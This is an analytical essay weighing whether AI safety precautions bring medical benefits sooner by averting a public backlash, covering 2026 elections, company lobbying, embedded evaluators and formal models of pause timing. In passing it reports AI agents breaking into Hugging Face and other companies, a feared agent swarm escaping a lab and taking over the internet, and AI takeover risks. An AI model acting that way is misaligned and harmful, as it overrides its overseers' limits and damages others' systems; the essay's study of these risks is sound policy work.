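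This evidence is limited. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had pro-AI records. But Republicans in Congress generally supported data centres, so those who kept their seats may have had similar records. Voters were also thinking about the cost of living, corruption and Trump. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, also mention that national political conditions were strongly unfavourable to Republicans.

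These restrictions could still matter more for medicine than the bills about rogue agents. Every use of AI needs computing power, so a ban on new data centres would also affect the search for cancer drugs. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for a moratorium on new data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the new data centre capacity planned in the United States. If computing power became scarce, large banks and technology companies could outbid a small medical company for it. However, developers might build in another state or country instead.

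Like the European campaign against GM crops, this backlash did not depend on an accident. AI companies could have reduced it by dealing more openly with local people and paying the full cost of their electricity. These precautions are sensible, but they differ from the safety testing that people who make the backlash argument usually recommend.

### Planning for "the day after"

Some AI companies expect a much stronger reaction to a real disaster. Curi reports that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have privately been considering what would happen after a catastrophe. They think the most likely one is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not regard as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event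 within six to twelve months.

The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would run into difficulties. Many members of Congress know little about the technology, and the economy depends heavily on AI spending. Anyone can already download many capable models, so closing the leading laboratories would not remove the danger. For now the companies mainly want to educate lawmakers, hoping to influence the laws Congress would pass after a disaster.

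Blame for an AI disaster might be hard to assign. Curi describes a hacker from China who allegedly used several AI tools, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. If a similar attack caused a disaster, the public would have no single culprit, whereas it would have one if a swarm of agents escaped from one laboratory.

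The report is evidence only of what executives fear, which may differ from what would happen. Warning lawmakers that a disaster could lead to bad laws also helps executives argue for the laws they prefer. Still, the report shows that at least some companies are planning for a possible backlash.

### Was 2026 a fair test?

None of these accounts of the pauses, bills and elections mentions a delayed drug, clinical trial or hospital system. This is only weak evidence that there was no delay, because if a pause kept a researcher from starting a project for a few weeks, nobody would have much reason to report it.

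The incidents may have been too mild to test the argument. They had several of the qualities that Slovic linked to alarm, but most people could not name anyone who had been harmed, and a break-in at a company that hosts AI models is remote from ordinary life. The executives in Curi's account expect the real revolt to follow the first serious harm.

The other interpretation is that backlash is weaker than the argument assumes. The public already distrusted AI companies, OpenAI was clearly responsible for the July attack, and an election was less than four months away. Even so, the bills did not pass quickly, and OpenAI soon resumed training its models. Investors did not abandon the industry either. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* reports that Anthropic went ahead with a "turbulent $2 trillion public offering" after the election.

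Four months is a short time, though. Congress took nearly a year to pass the 1962 drug law after doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects. Trump also opposes slowing AI and can veto legislation, so the federal response partly reflects who was president. The new Congress may begin with investigations, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas.

The first interpretation is more convincing for disasters, because nothing in 2026 resembled one, but the second better fits the evidence on smaller incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and within weeks OpenAI had resumed the training it had paused. If a company expects only a short pause in training, fear of a backlash gives it little reason to be careful until something much worse happens.

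## Who says that safety brings the benefits sooner, and how they act on it

AI companies often say that safety and progress go together, but few people claim outright that caution would bring cures sooner. Egan and Salvador come closest, in their 2025 commentary on a possible AI Chernobyl. Developers usually make the weaker claim that people will enjoy AI's benefits only if it is safe. That could be true even if making AI safe delayed the benefits by several years.

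### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade rests on this weaker claim. He explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that he had been imagining a civilization "where the risks had been addressed". He did not promise the same progress from carelessly built AI.

By September, Amodei thought the whole industry was moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. He still calls building AI too fast "reckless". He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up.

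Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models become that capable could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in the pause that some researchers proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

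Amodei's main reason for slowing down is to prevent a disaster, not the backlash that might follow. But the disaster he describes is an accident that society could recover from, so the risk of a backlash would strengthen his case.

OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if a careful rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported Amodei's September proposal, saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

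Three weeks later Altman seemed to say the opposite. When a Politico interviewer asked how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, he replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". According to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026), he linked this to his preference for "lighter touch" regulation while society learns to cope with the harms. Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the bad things included mass extinction.

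Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI* reports that Altman opposed restricting AI enough to rule out major cyberattacks, fraud and other misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with it. It reports that he was also unwilling to accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI.

This position is coherent, since societies accept some deaths from cars and medicines. However, AI executives privately expect a major cyberattack to set off a public revolt. Altman's bargain would be bad for patients if the attack led to restrictions that delayed cures for years. The angry response to his remark suggests that the public would not accept such an attack in return for cures.

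### Different hopes for a "Chernobyl moment"

People who predict an AI Chernobyl disagree about whether the reaction would be bad. Michael Wooldridge, who made the Hindenburg comparison, thinks it would be, and Futurism cites a report in The Economist that AI leaders have a similar fear. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company who thought governments would regulate AI properly only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. On that view, the reaction would bring needed regulation, though the disaster itself would be terrible.

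Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, said something similar in the autumn of 2026. The Hungarian news site 444 reports that he expected an AI disaster like Chernobyl that year or the next, such as a huge power cut or a hack that stopped the world's payment systems for a week. He thought people would recover, and that the shock might bring world leaders other than Trump to their senses.

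Hinton compared the summer's agent attacks to Three Mile Island. The attacks resemble that accident more as a warning than in their consequences. American regulators tightened the rules on reactors after Three Mile Island, without waiting for Chernobyl, but by December 2026 Congress had passed nothing comparable for AI.

He also wants regulators to approve AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, developers would need convincing statistical evidence that a new model does more good than harm before releasing it. He compares the current approach to letting thalidomide onto the market and dealing with the injuries afterwards. The comparison is fair for safety testing, but the efficacy requirement in the 1962 drug law contributed to the drug lag. Net benefit would be even harder to prove for a general-purpose model, which people might use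 to write letters, design proteins or hack computers.

### The case against caution, and against alarm

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen claims that slowing AI will cause deaths and calls preventing AI that could have saved people "a form of murder". He treats caution as purely harmful and ignores any delay that an accident might cause.

Vice President J. D. Vance made a more political argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Egan and Salvador, writing the following month, also feared excessive regulation but, unlike Vance, thought a preventable accident was the most likely cause of it.

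Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), who also oppose regulation, argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that frightening rhetoric leads policymakers to adopt rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation", though they accept that AI can pose real threats. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. The signs they look for include religious language about the end of the world, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls that ignore the drawbacks. One of their examples is a magazine editor who proposed an indefinite ban on AI, inspired by a fictional war against computers in the *Dune* novels.

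The technopanic argument has some historical support, since the whooping cough vaccine scare and the European reaction against GM food both arose without an accident. People who publicly predict an AI Chernobyl therefore have reason to consider whether the prediction itself might provoke restrictions.

But the alarm about AI in 2023 had little lasting effect on American law. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed the best-known state bill in 2024. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors were also writing two years before AI agents broke into real companies, and some of the warnings they criticised now look less far-fetched.

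Amodei agrees with part of their complaint. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he thought "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He added that the danger was much closer in 2026, just as such warnings were going out of fashion. Public alarm can therefore fall while the danger grows, and calming the public does not make the models safer.

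### How the companies have acted

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for its next models. In February 2026 it dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change weakens the commitment when it would matter most, because a company is most tempted to take risks in a close race.

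Anthropic's decision to drop the promise is defensible if less careful companies would take its place. But it also shows that the company was unwilling to accept what it would lose by stopping alone, even if a later accident might hurt the whole industry. Seven months later, Amodei proposed that companies coordinate a slowdown, partly so that none would have to sacrifice a commercial advantage. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training in August after its own security failures, so dropping the promise did not rule out stopping.

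Both companies have also changed how they lobby. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill that the governor vetoed, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules.

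By October 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position on regulation. The Greek news site Dnews reports that OpenAI was supporting stricter state laws than it had previously accepted, and that its lobbyists had backed a bipartisan bill to put independent safety evaluators inside the leading companies. The company changed its position after its AI agents had caused a lot of trouble, which suggests that embarrassing incidents persuaded it more than general arguments about safety.

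At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could improve itself, and control the pace of the most advanced models. Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that keep out competitors. The company answers that its proposals cover only the leading models and should slow their developers while helping smaller firms. Small drug companies would benefit from such a law if it left them alone, though those that rely on the leading models would still have to wait for better ones.

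The embedded evaluators are the most concrete result so far. Anthropic committed to them in September without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems by mid-October. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

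| Level | What the evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow set of questions | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Findings without approval, but Anthropic can remove some details |
| 3, used by METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Much the same as level 2 |

METR can publicly dispute anything that Anthropic removes, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions about risks. This arrangement was not easy to reach. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator who wants to be invited back a reason to soften its criticism.

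Six people may be too few. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another specialist called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and argued that models going rogue are a business risk. This is the commercial version of the claim that safety brings benefits. Evaluators are a good example of it because they need not slow development much, but that also makes a company's acceptance of them weak evidence of what it would do if safety required giving up six months of progress.

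### Does the claim hide a trade-off?

Critics could reasonably suspect that "safety brings the benefits sooner" is a slogan that lets companies avoid an awkward choice between safety and speed. Careful testing takes time, and engineers who look for security flaws cannot spend the same hours improving a model. If safety work had no downsides for companies, they would not need laws or coordination to make them do more of it.

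Some advocates do go too far in denying this. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. Their best evidence is aviation. In 1959 an American or Canadian passenger had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years in the United States or Europe. That makes flying

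29,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1,160 times safer.

Rules surely helped, and few people would fly as often at the 1959 level of risk. But engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and the figures cannot show how much of the change regulators caused. They also do not show that passengers got jets any earlier. Eguiluz and colleagues then define innovation as responsible innovation, so a technology that harms people does not count. That definition removes the trade-off but does not shorten a patient's wait for a drug.

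A better reply is to admit the trade-off and ask how large it is. A few weeks of testing could have revealed the Comet's weak cabin, and security checks on an AI company's test environments probably take about as little time. When precautions are this quick, taking them brings the benefits sooner even if the chance of a long backlash is modest.

The reply is much weaker for a long slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. He would like to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He may be right about the danger, but a delay that long would probably hold up some cures, so it needs a justification other than getting them sooner.

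Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can influence the others more, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is less well supported. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. If careful work cannot make the risks small enough, a moderate slowdown could make patients wait longer without preventing a disaster.

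### Do people who fear extinction use the argument as a tactic?

Many voters care more about cancer than about superintelligence, so someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason to talk about delayed cures. A sceptic might therefore see the backlash argument as a cover for people who want to stop AI altogether.

There is little public sign of this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about cures by saying that superintelligence would kill the patients too. Lifland also argues that superintelligence would be hard to control. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton says of an AI takeover that "you don’t get a second chance", so he does not treat it as a recoverable accident. Egan and Salvador do use the backlash argument, but people trying to stop AI would have little reason to recommend measures as modest as theirs.

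Even if some people used the argument tactically, it could still be correct. A person who fears extinction and also believes that a disaster would hurt patients can honestly make the second point to someone who doesn't share the fear. People can also question the other side's motives, since Andreessen invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments slowed them down.

People's motives matter more when they move from making the argument to proposing a policy. Fear of a backlash can justify months of testing, but anyone who uses it to support an indefinite ban is asking for the same kind of delay that a backlash would cause. What people say after an accident is a fair test of their sincerity. Those who really want to protect patients should support exemptions for medical research, even when public anger would make a complete shutdown possible.

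## Comparing the delay from caution with the delay from a backlash

A precaution that takes time can still bring cures sooner on average if it lowers the chance of a long backlash enough. The reduction needed depends on how long the precaution takes and how long the backlash would last.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a precaution delays cures by *c* years, and that a backlash would delay them by *D* years. Each percentage point that the precaution takes off the chance of a backlash saves a hundredth of *D* on average. The precaution therefore brings cures sooner when

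reduction in the chance of a backlash > *c* ÷ *D*.

For example, six months of safety testing reduces the expected delay only if it cuts the chance of a ten-year backlash by more than 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 percentage points. If the testing lowers the chance from 20% to 10%, it takes half a year and saves one year on average. If it lowers the chance only to 17%, it saves about four months on average, so patients wait longer than they would have without it. If the backlash would last only one year, the same testing would have to cut the chance by more than 50 points, which is impossible if the chance was only 20%.

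You can use this rule without knowing how many people would die in a year of delay, because that number applies to both delays and cancels out. But the rule does assume that every year of delay is equally harmful.

A short precaution can be worthwhile even if it makes a much longer delay only slightly less likely. The Comet's crashes caused a delay of up to two years. To justify ten weeks of cabin testing, the tests only had to make the crashes about 10 percentage points less likely. The cabin was so weak that the crashes were close to certain, so there was far more risk than that to remove.

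### How long to wait if waiting makes AI safer

Developers can also choose how long to be careful. The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers, not a published estimate.

Let *p*₀ be the chance that a new AI system causes an accident and a backlash if its developer releases it today. While the developer works on safety, this chance falls by the same proportion each year, so after *t* years it is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*). The number *r* measures how fast safety improves: at 0.7 the risk halves every year, and at 0.2 it falls by about 18% a year. The expected delay, meaning the average weighted by probability, is

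*t* + *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*) × *D*.

The first term is the wait itself, and the second is the delay from a possible backlash. Waiting longer helps until another year would reduce the risk by only 1 ÷ *D*, which is the break-even rule again. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the best wait,

*t*\* = ln(*p*₀ × *r* × *D*) ÷ *r*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *p*₀ × *r* × *D* is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait.

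Take a starting risk of 30%, safety that improves at 0.7, and a backlash of ten years. Then

*t*\* = ln(0.3 × 0.7 × 10) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.1 years.

The risk falls to about 14%, and the expected delay falls from 3.0 years to 2.5. A six-month wait would achieve most of that reduction, bringing the expected delay down to 2.6 years. But a wait of more than about two and a half years would be worse for patients than no wait.

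If safety improves at a rate of only 0.2, the product is 0.6 and the best choice is to release the system immediately. A year of waiting would cut the risk by about 5 points, which saves only roughly six months. Very fast progress also shortens the best wait, to about nine months at a rate of 3, because the safety work is soon done.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends most on how long the backlash would last. With a starting risk of 30%, waiting is worthwhile only if the backlash would last at least 4.8 years when safety improves quickly, or 16.7 years when it improves slowly.

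| Length of backlash | Interruption of similar length | Best wait, *r* = 0.7 | Expected delay without and with that wait | Best wait, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 | None | 8 days either way | None |
| 2 years | Long-distance jet travel after the Comet crashes, at most | None | 0.6 years either way | None |
| 6 years | Rotavirus vaccine | 4 months | 1.8 years, little changed | None |
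| 20 years | Lyme disease vaccine | 2.1 years | 6.0 and 3.5 years | 11 months |
| 30 years | New American reactors | 2.6 years | 9.0 and 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the case for waiting, because *D* should include only the delay that an avoidable accident causes. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and there is no good evidence that the Lyme vaccine caused the arthritis that patients blamed on it.

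### When failure means death

Bostrom's timing model works in much the same way, except that a failed launch kills everyone instead of causing a backlash. He adds the years people can expect to live before superintelligence arrives to the years they gain if it succeeds, and looks for the launch date that makes the total largest. Before the launch, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1 in 40 a year. Afterwards the rate, *m*₁, is 1 in 1,400. The risk of failure falls steadily with safety work, as in the model above, and the best wait is

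*t*\* = ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] ÷ *r*.

With a starting risk of 30% and *r* of 0.7, this gives a recommended wait of 3.1 years, by which time the risk is about 3%. With *r* of 0.2, it gives 5.1 years. Both waits are longer than those from the backlash model for the same numbers, because dying is worse than waiting ten years for a cure. For the backlash model to give a wait of 3.1 years, the backlash would have to last about 43 years, roughly as long as the average person has left to live.

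The formula assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which makes its waits too short. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, about three times Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, and only deaths during a wait count against waiting. With the actual rate of roughly 0.75% a year, the waits become about 5 and 11 years. These are somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the change is large enough to weaken Bostrom's general finding that delays should be short.

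Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses the 0.75% figure in a reply to Bostrom. If safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, another year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith also cares about future generations, for whom the main drawback of delay is another year of exposure to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts the chance that one of these destroys civilisation at about 0.1% a year, so for future generations a reduction of just over 0.1 points would justify the delay. He thinks safety research could easily achieve such reductions for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

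Someone who fears only a ten-year backlash should accept another year's delay only if it cuts the risk of that backlash by 10 percentage points, which is at least ten times the reduction Carlsmith requires. The danger of a backlash therefore cannot justify a long pause, and anyone who wants one has to rely mainly on the danger of extinction.

Bostrom also thinks a pause would help most in the weeks or months after developers have built a system of the dangerous kind but before they release it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest then because researchers can study the system itself, and they can learn only so much from weaker ones. Progress would later slow as they ran out of easy problems. OpenAI's September pause, which uncovered security flaws, is a small example of what such a period might achieve.

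In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers run safety tests as they work. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The best policy is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

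The best time to launch also differs between people. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. These differences also complicate the backlash model. A patient with two years to live gains nothing if caution shortens a delay from thirty years to three, because they would die before either delay ended. An average delay therefore hides a conflict between today's patients and those who will fall ill later.

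### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number who might live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the wider question for later. Häggström finds the disclaimer too convenient and worries that policymakers will take the results literally.

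Another complaint is that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. Häggström thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody built superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

The complaint about consent is the stronger of the two, because a longer life expectancy does not give one group the right to gamble with everyone else's lives. The backlash model also leaves out consent, which may be a practical mistake, since people especially dread hazards that others impose on them. If a company took a risk that most people had rejected, an accident would probably cause a longer backlash than the same accident in a project the public had supported.

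### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The models so far assume that a system becomes safer while its developers wait. Economists have also studied whether society learns more about a new technology's dangers by waiting or by using it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. For example, if they start with a 30% belief that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would reveal itself after five years on average, their belief should fall to about 5% after ten years without a disaster.

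The best policy in this model is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and spread the technology faster as confidence grows. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), says only that adoption "typically" speeds up in this way. If governments can't set a separate tax for each sector, it may be wise to ban the technology temporarily in the most dangerous ones. For AI, this could mean letting hospitals use scan-reading software while restricting autonomous agents with access to power grids.

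A more surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. As a technology becomes more capable, its misuse becomes more harmful. If the eventual benefits are very large and still growing, losing the first year or two also matters relatively little. This partly answers the objection that AI is too valuable to delay. However, the result depends on damage growing in proportion to the technology's abilities. It also treats people as a single household that lives to enjoy the later benefits, when in fact some people would die during the delay and never receive them.

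Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the chance of discovering a disaster is the same whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. The economist Joshua Gans has questioned this kind of assumption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, explains his view that a pause is useful only if people can learn about the harms during it. If they can learn only by using the technology, a pause delays both the learning and the benefits, and society should go ahead unless the possible harm is extreme. In the backlash model, *r* would then be close to zero, and it would be best not to wait.

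*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, using a technology more widely reveals its dangers but cannot be undone, while waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. A company chooses how fast to expand. It cares less about the harm to society than a regulator would, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company can expand in each period. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives and holds it down if the news is bad. The company faces no penalty below the cap, so it is free to go more slowly if it privately discovers a danger. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how much risk it wants to take. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the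 only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof does not determine where the cap should be, and a regulator would still have to measure how far each company had expanded.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow expansion gives people time to build defences, such as better laws or safety methods. But they think the pause that some researchers called for in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, since people had learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. They wrote this in a version dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack showed that people can also learn from expansion through the accidents it causes. Developers would learn almost as much, at less risk, by releasing a model to a few customers first and then more widely if nothing goes wrong.

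### How a pause can backfire

Caution can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. A pause could make AI more dangerous, and it could also discredit caution. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, or if people demanded one and no disaster followed, the public might ignore a later warning that was correct. Governments might also write rules that produced paperwork and slowed useful products without making anything safer.

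A pause also carries political dangers. A government might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce it, or countries might accuse one another of cheating. A campaign for a pause could become violent or lead companies to unite against safety researchers. And if more advanced AI would have helped defend people against weaker AI that already exists, a pause would leave people exposed for longer.

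How likely these problems are depends on the kind of pause.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company gives up some of its lead | A competitor catches up | The pause may be too short to help |
| A government stops development in its own country | A political decision | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, lasting too long |
| Countries agree on a ban | A joint decision by governments | Cheating, or a permanent end to advanced AI because no country can continue |

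The danger most relevant to patients is that a short pause could become a permanent ban. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who plans to enter cold water but always decides to wait another minute. They may keep postponing the launch without ever intending to cancel it. This could also happen if the people with power were always fairly young and healthy, since they would have less reason to hurry than the sick.

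Even a small chance of this makes a pause much more expensive. Suppose that a planned six-month pause has a 5% chance of lasting ten years. Its expected length is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 1 year.

The pause would then have to cut the chance of a ten-year backlash by almost 10 percentage points, instead of 5, to be worthwhile. Safety tests with a fixed end date are less likely to have this problem than an open-ended moratorium.

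Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a broad political movement against AI than if officials design it for practical reasons. A moratorium after a disaster would probably come from such a movement. This supports the claim that limits set before a disaster would be shorter, although a campaign for early limits could also create such a movement.

Carlsmith supports efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, but he shares some of these fears. He warns that clumsy restraint could lead to backlash or polarisation without making AI safer. He also criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after something like a formal proof of safety, because waiting continues to do harm however small the remaining risk becomes. The Philippine court order that stopped Golden Rice until its developers resolved every safety issue has the same fault.

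### What the simple model leaves out

The backlash model counts only delay, so it ignores the people an accident kills directly. We can include them by converting deaths into years of delay. If 6 million people die for each year that cures are delayed, an accident that kills 600,000 people adds about a tenth of a year to *D*. One that kills 30 million adds five years and raises the best wait in the main example from 1.1 years to 1.6. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reaches a similar conclusion about faster science, which improves health but could help terrorists engineer viruses. In his model, the benefits outweigh the harms unless the new dangers raise the world's death rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points a year, or about 12 million deaths a year at today's population. It is much less clear whether the benefits outweigh the harms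 if science could destroy civilisation.

A backlash may also stop only part of medical research. If a ten-year halt affected half of it, the average delay would be about five years, and the best wait in the main example would shrink from 1.1 years to less than a month. Research can also partly decline without a ban. Gans (2024) cites a study which found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' legal liability. If other countries continued their research, the delay for patients might be shorter still, provided they could buy the resulting drugs.

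In the model, AI is released once, but companies release new systems several times a year. If each of five releases had a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 23%. Pausing for six months before each release would add up to two and a half years. A lasting improvement, such as a secure environment for testing agents, would be far better because it delays release only once and protects every later release.

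The history of GM food suggests that some backlashes would happen however careful the developers were. The risk of such a backlash adds to the expected delay but does not justify a longer wait, because waiting cannot reduce that risk.

Rivals who refuse to wait are a harder problem. If a company is responsible for only a fifth of the accident risk, its caution can remove at most that fifth. Patients would also lose less from its delay because its competitors would carry on, so the trade-off for patients might be about the same. But the company would still lose by waiting alone.

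Carlsmith argues that this kind of race is not always hopeless. In his example, two countries are deciding whether to rush towards superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the other country to rush, you have reason to rush too. But if you expect it to wait, waiting is better, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. If each country expects the other to rush, both will rush, even though each would have been willing to wait.
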